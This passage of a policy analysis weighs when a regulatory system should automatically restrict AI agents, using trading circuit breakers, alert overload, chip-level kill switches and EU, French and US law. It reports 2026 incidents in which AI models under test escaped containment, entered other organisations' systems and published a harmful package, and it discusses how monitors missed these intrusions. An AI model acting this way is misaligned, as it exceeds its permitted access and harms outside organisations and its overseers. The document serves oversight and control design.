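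Under the act-or-wait test, those emails did not justify an immediate automatic stop. The orders that triggered them were not the ones that later caused the losses, and staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate before serious harm began. A sensible rule would have alerted a person at 8:01 and kept the router disconnected at 9:30 if nobody had resolved the error. When a flag comes before the harm, the system can alert a person first and act directly if that person does not decide in time.

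After 9:30, waiting was no longer reasonable. The unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked this limit to anything that could stop orders. At the average rate, the account would have exceeded its limit in about one second. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, but their monitoring screen sent no automated alerts, did not display the limits, and was slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy.

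Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Disconnecting the router would have been safer because it did not require finding the cause.

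Stopping the router by mistake would also have been expensive, because it handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares. If a false alarm at the opening had cost Knight and its customers $10 million, the threshold would have been 10 / (10 + 460), or about 2%. That figure relies on hindsight, but a position thousands of times over its limit would have justified a stop on any reasonable estimate. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build them.

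### When there are too many alerts to read

Both firms had *alert overload*, meaning their systems produced so many messages that people stopped reading them or missed the ones that mattered. Citigroup's traders had grown used to the pop-up. After an earlier trading error in November 2020, one trader told the bank that it appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. According to the PRA, two internal reviews that year also found that managers in the share-trading business did not monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks. A high rate of overrides would have shown that the warnings had lost their effect.

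Citigroup's monitoring staff had the same difficulty during the 2022 incident. Within six seconds, 284 alerts about oversized orders appeared on a screen monitored by a desk that was covering for absent colleagues. The desk was phoning other desks and checking news services to find out why the market was falling, and did not escalate the alerts. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 notices that the trading system had suspended an order. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

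Filtering reduced the number of alerts but concealed the size of the problem. Grouping the alerts would have been better, because all 284 concerned one basket from one trader. A single message that the trader had just sent 284 oversized orders would have been harder to overlook.

How a system ranks its alerts also matters. In May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client in a closing auction, and the exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The monitoring system listed rejections without ranking them by size or urgency, and it did not connect the two orders. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but did not see the rejected sale until the auction had closed, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

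Reviewers with several open cases should start with the one where delay is expected to do the most harm. If each case takes equally long and the systems stay on in the meantime, that is the case with the highest *p* × *h*. Suppose one flag has a 30% chance of being right about a breach that does 1,000 units of harm per minute, and another has a 90% chance of being right about a breach that does 50. Reviewers should start with the first flag, even though it is less certain, because its expected harm is 300 units per minute of delay, compared with 45 for the second.

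Overload also changes the act-or-wait calculation, because *T* includes the time a case spends in the queue. The detector in the earlier example raised 293 flags. If one person reviews them at ten minutes each, the work takes about 49 hours, and the average case waits about 24. A regulator that entered ten minutes into the formula would badly underestimate the harm from waiting. But a system that stopped all 293 agents before review would leave about 198 compliant ones stopped for a day on average, so the remedy for a long queue is usually to raise fewer, more accurate flags.

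The absence of alerts can be as misleading as too many of them. In May 2021, a Citigroup algorithm sent an exchange about 600 orders per second for a single share. A software bug had switched off the control that would have alerted Citigroup's monitoring staff. The exchange noticed, and Citigroup stopped the algorithm 18 minutes later, after it had sent more than a million orders. A regulatory system should therefore test its detectors regularly with cases that ought to trigger them.

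### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

The trading failures lasted minutes. In 2026, AI models under test entered other organisations' systems, and most of these incidents went unnoticed for much longer.

OpenAI had warning signs weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, and the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. In the timeline accompanying OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the alert that led the company to the intrusion came eight days later, on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day.

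By then the victim, Hugging Face, had already responded. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI. The company's security team also stopped the activity, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was faster. The unauthorised activity in its tests began on 25 July, and its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI noted that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now adding such monitoring.

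Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company discovered it only when it reviewed old test records on 23 and 24 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations the company had reached had not noticed anything either. In one of the three incidents, the model stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real. A Google model did the same during a test in May, according to Google's account in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

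In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a harmful package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, which limited the damage, but 15 computers had already run it.

Most of the delay in these incidents came before the breach was flagged, and direct action cannot shorten that delay. If AISI's software had stopped the tests by itself, it would have saved at most an hour out of about three days. In Anthropic's case, an automatic stop would have changed nothing, because nothing was flagged until the review in July. A regulator whose detectors take weeks to detect a breach should improve them before considering whether to give them the power to act.

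OpenAI's alert of 27 June is the exception. A person reviewed it and let the test continue, and the intrusion began two weeks later. Pausing an internal test wastes some computing time and delays some research, but this harm is small compared with that of a break-in at another company, so the threshold for an automatic pause should have been low. How well automatic pauses would have worked also depends on how many similar alerts were harmless.

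A public regulator may hear of an incident later still. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the European Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report that the AI Act required about another escape in May.

Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has required staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually wants software to shut down severe cases by itself.

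The time limit is useful because it prevents the longest delays. In the earlier example, where nine flags in ten got a decision within five minutes and the tenth waited ten hours, a pause after 30 minutes would cut the average length of a real breach from about 65 minutes to 7.5. The system would also pause any compliant agent whose flag nobody had cleared by then. But OpenAI's rule still relies on its staff to carry out the pause, so if nobody answers the alert at night, the activity continues unless software enforces the deadline.

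## Choosing an action that is limited and can be undone

A regulatory system usually has options between stopping an agent completely and doing nothing. It can slow the agent down, block one of its transactions or cut off its access to one other system. These actions can be worth taking when a flag is too weak to justify a full stop.

### Six actions, from lightest to heaviest

The times in this table are rough estimates for an agent that runs on a company's servers. A *credential* is the password or digital key an agent uses to log in to another system.

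| Action | What it stops | Who else it hurts | Time to undo | Who must cooperate technically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing an agent | Harm that builds up over many steps | Customers, who wait longer | Seconds | Whoever runs the agent or the systems it uses |
| Blocking one transaction | That transaction | The other party to it | Seconds, unless a deadline has passed | Whoever processes the transaction |
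| Suspending a credential | Everything the agent does in one outside system | Customers with unfinished tasks there | Minutes | Whoever issued the credential |
| Pausing a service | Everything the service does | All its customers | Minutes to hours | The provider or its cloud company |
| Fining the provider | Nothing immediately | Customers, if prices rise | Days or weeks, by refund | Nobody |
| Withdrawing a model | Every service built on the model | The customers of all those services | Weeks, or never | The provider and everyone who holds a copy |

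A regulator can slow an agent by limiting how many actions it may take in a row before a person must step in. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) calls this an *autonomy limit* and recommends one for all advanced agents, because a long series of individually harmless actions can end in disaster. Developers would propose a limit and submit evidence that shorter sequences are safe. A regulator could also use the idea more narrowly, by cutting the limit for a flagged agent from, say, 500 actions to 20. Osogami suggests that agents could count their own actions, but if an agent is already under suspicion, the systems it uses should keep the count.

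Wiles proposes rationing an agent's electricity or computing power. Outsiders can measure how much computing power an agent uses even if they cannot follow its reasoning. But rationing is a crude control, since sending one harmful email takes very little computing power.

Blocking a single transaction is more precise. EU law requires exchanges to reject orders beyond preset limits on price and volume, while other trading continues, as Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) explain in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*. However, the regulatory system has to identify a harmful transaction before it goes through, and it can do nothing about the ones it misses.

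Suspending a credential works even if nobody knows what the agent will try next. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that cloud companies already suspend customers' accounts and restrict their access to AI chips. But a suspended customer can move to a cloud company in another jurisdiction, and a company that owns its hardware does not need a cloud account.

Fines are a poor emergency measure because they do not stop a breach in progress. Their deterrent effect depends on their size and likelihood, not on whether the regulator issues them today or next week, so it loses little by having a person confirm each fine first.

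Withdrawing a model is the hardest action to undo. The provider could put the model back online quickly, but the companies that built on it may already have switched to a competitor. Withdrawal may also fail to stop the harm from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because, as Ansari notes, nobody can recall or patch the copies already downloaded. In the EU, only the Commission can order the withdrawal of a general-purpose model.

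The order in the table usually holds, but not always. Blocking one bid just before a deadline can cost a provider more than pausing its whole service on a quiet Sunday.

### When a limit is better than a full stop

The single detector in the earlier example raised 293 flags, of which 95 (32%) were right. Suppose that a real breach does 30,000 units of harm before a person reviews it, and that wrongly stopping a compliant agent does 20,000. If the system stops all 293 agents, it prevents 95 × 30,000 = 2.85 million units of harm but causes 198 × 20,000 = 3.96 million, a net harm of about 3,800 units per flag.

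Suppose the system only limits the flagged agents, for example by letting each send ten messages an hour. If this prevents 90% of the harm from a real breach and does 4,000 of harm to a compliant agent, the system prevents 95 × 27,000 = 2.57 million of harm and does 198 × 4,000 = 0.79 million. The net gain is about 6,000 per flag with the same detector.

If an action prevents only a share *s* of a harm *H* and costs *K* when the flag is wrong, the act-or-wait test becomes

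*p* > *K* / (*K* + *sH*).

For the limit, the threshold is 4,000 / 31,000, or about 13%. For the full stop, it is still 40%.

| Precision | Average gain from a full stop | Average gain from the limit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −15,000 | −900 | Wait for a person |
| 32% | −3,800 | 6,000 | Limit |
| 54% | 7,000 | 12,700 | Limit |
| 96% | 28,000 | 25,800 | Full stop |

At 54% precision, a full stop passes the act-or-wait test, but the expected net benefit of the limit is almost twice as large. Compared with the limit, a full stop prevents another 3,000 of harm when the flag is right and causes another 16,000 of harm when it is wrong. A full stop is therefore the better choice only if precision is above 16,000 / 19,000, or 84%.

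The 90% is an assumption, but the result does not depend much on it. At 32% precision, the limit is still worthwhile even if it prevents only 28% of the harm. However, some breaches can happen under almost any limit. An agent limited to ten messages an hour can still publish a confidential database in one of them. If the limit prevents only 10% of the harm, precision must be at least 57% for the limit to be worthwhile.

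### How trading pauses work

Many stock exchanges have long used software to act directly, by automatically pausing trading in a share whose price moves too fast. The United States introduced its current scheme after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Operating Committee, which runs the scheme for the exchanges, publishes the rules.

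Software averages each share's price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around that average. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5% either way for most of the day, so a share that averaged $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest price any seller will accept falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest price any buyer will pay rises to the top, a 15-second countdown begins. If traders don't fill or cancel all the orders at that price within the 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes. The exchange can extend the pause by another five minutes, after which all markets may resume trading.

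Several features make this scheme suitable for automation. Anyone can work out the trigger in advance. The same formula applies to every share in a class and the pause binds every trader, so no official chooses whom to stop. The pause has a fixed length, and trading can resume without anyone proving that resuming is safe. Before any pause begins, the scheme takes the milder step of blocking individual trades at extreme prices outside the band.

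A pause also does not imply that anyone did wrong, because the software measures a price and does not need to establish who moved it or why. A regulatory system could similarly limit any agent that copies more than a set number of records per minute, and leave a person to decide whether that was a breach.

### Whether pauses calm the market

The effect of trading pauses is hard to measure because they happen when prices are already unstable. In Tokyo, paused shares were later more volatile than shares that had not paused, but that may only reflect the news that caused the pause. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, used a quirk of the Tokyo rules to avoid this problem. The exchange sets its triggers in yen, so one share may pause after moving 1.5% while another at a slightly different price has to move 3%, a difference that has little to do with the companies.

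A pause in trading reduces volatility over the next half hour by about 31%, according to an estimate from data on the 500 most valuable companies from 2014 to 2021. It also narrows the gap between buying and selling prices. Traders used the pause to place orders against the price movement, and about 14% of the movement had reversed by the time trading resumed. When Toyota's shares were due to open on 13 March 2020, during the pandemic crash, the orders implied a price of 5,850 yen. After a nine-minute pause, they opened at 5,926 yen. But pauses helped less with volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when a regulator would most want them to work.

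American evidence suggests the opposite. In *How effective are trading pauses?* (2019), Hautsch and Horvath found that pauses on Nasdaq helped traders settle on a price but caused extra volatility afterwards. They compared pauses with similar price movements from before the rules existed, and Kasahara and Yamada object that the market may have changed in the meantime. The Tokyo and American findings could both be right, because the pauses differ. In Tokyo, a pause ends as soon as new orders bring the price back into the permitted range, and half end within about three minutes. American pauses last at least five minutes and mostly affect small, rarely traded shares.

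The way trading restarts may matter as much as the pause. *NASDAQ Trading Halts* examined halts that followed company news. Volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level when trading reopened after five minutes of posting prices, but it rose much less when trading reopened the next day after 90 minutes of posting prices. Traders in the next-day reopenings also had a night to absorb the news, so the longer posting period may not explain the whole difference.

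### Pauses that spread or start needlessly

A pause on one exchange can unintentionally stop trading on others. Guillaumie and colleagues studied pauses in a sample of 10,000 shares and other instruments on EU exchanges between April and December 2016. When a share's main exchange paused, trading in it nearly stopped on other exchanges that were still open, because investors waited for the main exchange to set a price. They call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. However, a pause may benefit other companies' shares. Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018), in *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, found that shares still trading during a pause in London became less volatile and easier to trade. The hidden pauses are another reason to ask AI providers in advance who depends on their systems.

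On 24 August 2015, one safeguard seems to have set off many others. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds (collections of shares that themselves trade like a share) did not start trading on time that morning because of rules meant to prevent a crash. Many funds' prices then plunged, and exchanges paused trading 1,278 times. Of these pauses, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on schedule, so the late openings cannot explain all of the volatility.

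SEC staff found that a fund's size, usual trading volume and past volatility did not predict whether its trading would pause that day. A regulator may therefore be unable to tell from normal conditions which providers an automatic rule will affect in a crisis. The exchanges later changed how trading reopens, and Markets Media expected the change to reduce repeated pauses.

The software that applies the rule can also be wrong. On 3 June 2024, the New York Stock Exchange mistakenly paused trading in about 40 stocks (Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke, 2024, *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%*). According to a statement in The Stack (2024) from the company that distributes US share prices, it had just installed new software that may have miscalculated the price bands. It fixed the problem by switching to a backup data centre that still ran the previous version.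 Berkshire Hathaway shares that had closed at $627,400 traded at $185.10 that morning, and the exchange said it would cancel every trade within a stated minute at or below a stated price. A regulatory system should also keep its last working version ready and have a rule for reversing a faulty version's actions.

Publishing the trigger may make people rush to act before it is reached. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused the whole stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. Investors may have hurried to sell before they lost the chance. The rule halted trading on two of its first four days, and China soon abolished it, as MIT Sloan recounts. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) use a model to show a *magnet effect*, in which volatility rises sharply as the market nears the trigger and makes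 a halt more likely.

The Chinese triggers were also close together, so after the first pause, a further fall of about two percentage points closed the market. The American market-wide triggers are falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether publishing triggers makes markets more or less stable overall. Publishing a trigger also lets AI providers avoid it by complying, so a sensible compromise is to publish it but leave a wide gap before the next, heavier response.

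Narrow pauses seem to do less damage than broad ones. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, reported by Global Trading, found that traders were more reluctant to offer to buy and sell after market-wide halts than after halts in a single share. Part of the difference may come from the worse shocks that trigger market-wide halts.

### Enforcement through AI chips

Some proposals would enforce rules through the hardware that AI runs on. Ansari sorts 20 such mechanisms by purpose: seven monitor what chips are doing, six verify what their owners claim, and seven enforce a decision. Ansari also rates how close each is to being usable. The table lists the main examples, except those Ansari considers speculative.

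| Purpose | Usable now | Needs engineering work | Needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud billing records, power readings | Identity checks on cloud customers, locating chips by software | Counting calculations on the chip |
| Verification | Inspecting data centres | Checks that use existing security features in chips | Proof of how a company trained a model |
| Enforcement | Suspending cloud accounts, export controls, licensing based on reports | Limits on the size of chip clusters | Off-switches in chips, remote disabling |

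Suspending a cloud account is the only enforcement mechanism usable now that can quickly stop a particular customer. Export controls work at the point of sale, and a licensing scheme depends on what companies report.

In the most detailed design for an off-switch, each chip contains thousands of small security circuits, each controlling part of the logic that the chip needs to work. A circuit holds an allowance that runs down with use, and a digitally signed licence tops it up. If the allowance reaches zero, the circuit shuts off its part of the logic and the chip fails. An authority can therefore disable a chip remotely by refusing to renew its licence. Another scheme reduces an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance, so a job that normally takes an hour would take about four days. A third design detects tampering and responds by blowing tiny fuses, which permanently disables the chip.

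A mistake would probably do the most harm with remote disabling, because chips often serve many customers at once, though Ansari does not rank the mechanisms this way. Suppose a group of chips runs 500 agents like those in the earlier example, and the system flags one. Disabling the chips would still prevent only 30,000 of harm, but doing so by mistake would cause 500 × 20,000, or 10 million. Disabling them would be justified only if such flags were right more than 99.7% of the time. Suspending only the flagged agent's credential would avoid most of this harm.

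A chip stops when its licence expires, whereas trading can resume when a trading pause expires. A fault in the licensing service could therefore disable every compliant chip that depends on it. Wiles points out that an operator can turn a wrongly disconnected machine back on, while nobody can give a prisoner back lost years. However, the operator can't simply turn the machine back on if it was disabled by blowing a fuse rather than with an ordinary power switch.

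The political risk is just as serious, because whoever controls the licences could shut down another country's computing. Ansari expects many states to reject this. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip would reduce the danger, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. It would be safer to let any one of those governments switch chips back on, since correcting a mistake could take a long time if they all had to agree.

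None of this will be available soon. Ansari cites one estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years before enough chips have the feature.

### Ending a restriction

An automatic restriction should expire unless a person extends it or new evidence justifies keeping it. Without an expiry date, it can continue for as long as nobody reviews the case. Expiry also makes sense because a flag becomes weaker evidence of a problem as time passes without further signs of one.

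Suppose the system limits all 293 flagged agents and watches them for an hour. In that time, 80% of the agents in breach show another sign of a breach, compared with 2% of the compliant ones.

| After an hour | In breach | Compliant | Share in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A further sign | 76 | 4 | 95% |
| No further sign | 19 | 194 | 9% |

For the 213 agents with no further sign of a breach, the probability of a breach has dropped below the 13% needed to justify the limit, so the system should release them even if nobody has reviewed their cases. For the other 80, it has risen above the 84% needed to justify a full stop. Releasing the 213 would free 194 compliant agents and 19 in breach, which a person should still review later.

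Like the earlier figures for a second check, these are too optimistic if the detector repeats its mistakes. The limit can also hide further signs, because an agent limited to ten messages has fewer chances to send a harmful one. If providers know when the limit expires, some may behave well until then, so the system should keep checking released agents at irregular intervals.

A full stop needs a different rule, because a stopped agent produces no new evidence. If the flag that triggered the stop is very likely to be right, releasing the agent after an hour because the reviewer is asleep could do great harm. When the time runs out, the system could instead replace the stop with a limit and alert a more senior person. The agent would then resume part of its service and produce new evidence.

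A restriction should end early if the provider fixes the problem before the deadline. The Tokyo exchange ends a pause as soon as the price returns to the permitted range, and in the simulated market, fined firms could earn back their good standing. A notice of restriction should therefore state what triggered the restriction, which test the agent must pass to have it lifted, who runs the test, and when the restriction will end even if the agent hasn't passed.

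Service should also come back gradually. An agent that has been off for three hours may have a long queue of work, and trying to finish it all at once could overload other systems or trigger the same detector again. The provider can prepare for a shutdown by telling the regulator in advance where its agent can safely stop. For example, a scheduling agent can pause between two bookings, but if it stops after cancelling a patient's old appointment and before making the new one, the patient is left without an appointment.

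## Which decisions the law reserves for people, and whether their review works

Even a limited and reversible restriction may be illegal if software imposes it alone. Laws reserve some decisions for people, often for reasons that have little to do with the detector's accuracy. For example, two courts have decided which step in France's copyright warning process needs a person.

### France's two warnings

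Internet subscribers in France must make sure nobody uses their connection to pirate films, music or other protected works. Copyright owners' organisations record the IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) from which people share such works, and report them to Arcom, the French media regulator. Arcom then asks the internet provider who the subscriber is.

According to *Protecting copyright from piracy*, a summary by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, Arcom first sends the subscriber a warning. If piracy recurs within six months, Arcom can send a second warning by registered letter. If it recurs within a year of the second warning, Arcom tells the subscriber that prosecution is possible, and it can refer the case to a public prosecutor.

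In 2021 the authority received four million reports and referred 1,484 cases to prosecutors, about one for every 2,700 reports, according to EDRi's *A complete U-turn in jurisprudence* (2024). The authority automated its requests to internet companies for subscribers' names. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups, and one of its members, La Quadrature du Net, brought the legal challenge to the scheme.

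The Conseil d'État paused that case in July 2021 and asked the EU's Court of Justice, among other things, whether an automated check would be enough if the law required an independent review before Arcom obtained a subscriber's identity. It suggested that reviewing every request individually could prevent Arcom from doing its job.

On 30 April 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (case C-470/21) that Arcom may identify subscribers and take measures against them. But when the same person repeats the offence, Arcom needs approval from a court or an independent administrative body before it links that person's identity to the titles of the works, and this review "cannot be entirely automated".

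The Court restricted linking a subscriber's name to a list of works, not sending warnings as such. A name and address reveal little by themselves, but a film's title can hint at the subscriber's politics, religion or sexuality, and the hints add up with each new case. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) explains that the first two warnings do not mention the works and need no prior review, whereas by the third stage the authority (Hadopi, later Arcom) has gathered information from all three stages. EDRi also objects that authorities now have a reason to describe an intrusion as minor, because doing so spares them the prior review.

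France's Conseil d'État applied this ruling two years later, in *Association La Quadrature du Net et autres* (30 April 2026). It ordered the prime minister to repeal the parts of a 2010 decree that allowed a third link without independent authorisation, and refused the culture minister's request for a 12-month delay. In the meantime, Arcom may still link names to works, but only to send the first or second warning.

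A separate part of the decision lets Arcom request a subscriber's identity for a minor offence only if the internet company has stored it separately from more revealing data, such as location records. If the company has not done so, Arcom cannot find out whom to warn.

The decision also requires the reviewing body to be independent of Arcom and to have the power to refuse. The body must refuse if the suspected offence is an ordinary one and the link would reveal precise details of someone's private life. It may authorise the link if the evidence points to serious crime. Arcom has to wait for the body's answer except in a justified emergency.

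This division of work keeps human review feasible. If a person spent 15 minutes on each of the four million reports, the work would take a million hours, or about 760 people working six hours a day for 220 days a year. At the same rate, reviewing the 1,484 referrals would take 371 hours. Arcom does not refer every case it examines, so the number of third links must be somewhat higher than the number of referrals, but a small team could probably handle them.

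A regulatory system that checks AI agents could reach a similar legal limit if it linked named users to their conversations. The French rulings interpret an EU directive on telecommunications data, so they would not apply directly to most records of these conversations. Their reasoning could still apply, because a year of someone's questions to a chatbot reveals more about them than three film titles do.

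### Personal decisions, official discretion and complaints

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by software if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article to list when automated decisions are allowed, keeping the same three grounds.

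A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs off on it. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score calculated by the German company SCHUFA is itself an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A regulator whose staff approve nearly every flag could face the same argument. However, Article 22 protects only human beings, so a company that provides an AI system cannot invoke it.

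Section 35a of Germany's federal administrative procedure act, which covers companies, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Suppose a law gave providers 30 days to register an AI service and allowed the authority to extend the deadline in deserving cases. If a legal provision permitted it, software could reject a late registration for which no extension was possible, but it could not decide whether a provider deserved an extension.

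This rule fits the earlier distinction between conditions a machine can check and conditions that need judgement, but not exactly. A speed limit is easy to check, yet an official may have discretion over whether to act on a breach. Section 35a then rules out full automation, however accurate the measurement is.

The EU's Digital Services Act allows online platforms to remove posts automatically. If the user complains, Article 20 requires suitably qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint, which cannot be made solely by automated means. This suits platforms that make millions of decisions, because staff need to examine only the disputed ones. It does not help people who do not complain, and it cannot prevent harm that occurs before the complaint.

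| Law | What needs no prior human decision | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| French copyright scheme, after the rulings | Linking a name to works for the first two warnings | Authorising a third link |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with minor effects, and those under the three exceptions | Other decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a human being |
| German procedure act, section 35a | Decisions without discretion, if a legal provision permits automation | All other administrative decisions |
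| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Removing a post | Deciding the user's complaint |

### When a fine needs a jury

In the United States, a regulator that wants to fine companies automatically must also consider their right to a jury trial. The Seventh Amendment to the Constitution guarantees this right in many civil cases, and two recent Supreme Court decisions deal with fines that an agency itself imposes.

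The first was the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The SEC had used an in-house procedure to fine the investment adviser George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for securities fraud. The Court held that the SEC could not impose such a penalty without a jury. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the decision could call into question more than 200 laws under which agencies impose civil penalties.

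The second decision, *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), limited the effect of the first. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had issued penalty orders of about $57 million against AT&T and about $47 million against Verizon over their handling of customers' location data. On 4 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one, because the orders did not oblige the companies to pay.

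If a company ignores an FCC order to pay a fine, the agency cannot take the money, charge interest or hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. The Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the case as if the FCC had found no facts, so a jury makes the final decision. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties immediately, for example by taking part of someone's wages.

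Neither case concerned software, but together they suggest how much of the fining process an agency could automate. A regulatory system could prepare the evidence and calculate a proposed penalty, which the agency would issue after giving the company a chance to reply. Deducting the money from the company's account the same day would look much more like the procedure the Court rejected. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) mentions at least eleven other federal laws with procedures similar to the FCC's.

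A fine also deters less if nobody has to pay it yet. The Justice Department may decide not to sue, and the Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait to see whether it does. If a company expected a one-in-five chance of a lawsuit that it would certainly lose, a $57 million order would cost it $11.4 million on average, which is the figure the deterrence condition should use.

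The jury right applies mainly to money penalties. Orders to do or stop something historically came from courts of equity, which sat without juries, so *Jarkesy* does not by itself prevent an agency from suspending an AI service. The agency would still need a law authorizing the suspension.

### How the EU can order a model off the market

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding instead.

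The provider normally has a right to be heard before such a measure is taken. The AI Act takes this right from the EU's product safety rules, which give the provider at least ten working days to reply. In urgent cases the authority may act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

The Commission consulted on a draft of more detailed rules between 12 March and 9 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation*. It adopted the final version on 20 July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

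The procedure for a fine is slow and gives the provider protections. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to answer in up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see almost the whole file unredacted if they keep it confidential. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to decide, which can be extended to at most ten, not counting time in court.

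An emergency order is much faster. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence suggests one at first sight.

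An AI regulator would need interim measures like this one, but the Commission has to adopt them by formal decision, and nothing in the regulation lets software do so. Software could still shorten the work before that decision. The Commission can require access to a model's weights, its source code and the systems it runs on, and the regulation provides for real-time information sharing by providers. A detector could use this information to assemble the evidence for a prima facie finding, which an official would then check.

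The article on interim measures sets no end date for them. The Commission should therefore put an expiry date in each decision, for the same reasons that automatic restrictions need one.

These rules cover general-purpose models. Separate rules will cover the AI Office's proceedings about AI systems, which are the products built on models. Those rules were still a draft when the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, commented on them on 19 November. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, the institute broadly supported the safeguards on access to the file and asked for better protection of outsiders who give the Commission information.

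### A bill that would leave the decision to a court

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress would let a judge decide whether to block an AI model. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

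According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who tested the model. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

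In terms of the act-or-wait test, the objection is that the judge would have to weigh the cost of a wrongful stop but not the cost of waiting. This is slightly overstated, because the department must first prove that a catastrophe is imminent. But a fixed threshold is a poor substitute for comparing the two costs. If a wrongful block cost $100 million and the catastrophe $1 billion, the test would favour blocking at any probability of catastrophe above about 9% (0.1 / 1.1). A judge who required the catastrophe to be more likely than not would refuse to allow a block whenever the probability was between 9% and 50%.

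Going to court also takes time. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have up to 72 hours to report it to the department, which would then have to prepare its case. But the court procedure would make it harder for an official to shut down a company for political reasons, whereas in the EU the same institution investigates and decides. A common compromise in other areas of law is a short emergency order that lapses unless a judge confirms it.

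The bill may change. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the wording that overrides some state laws, and has suggested that later proposals will address some of the other criticisms. In its June 2026 statement *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company wrote that government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

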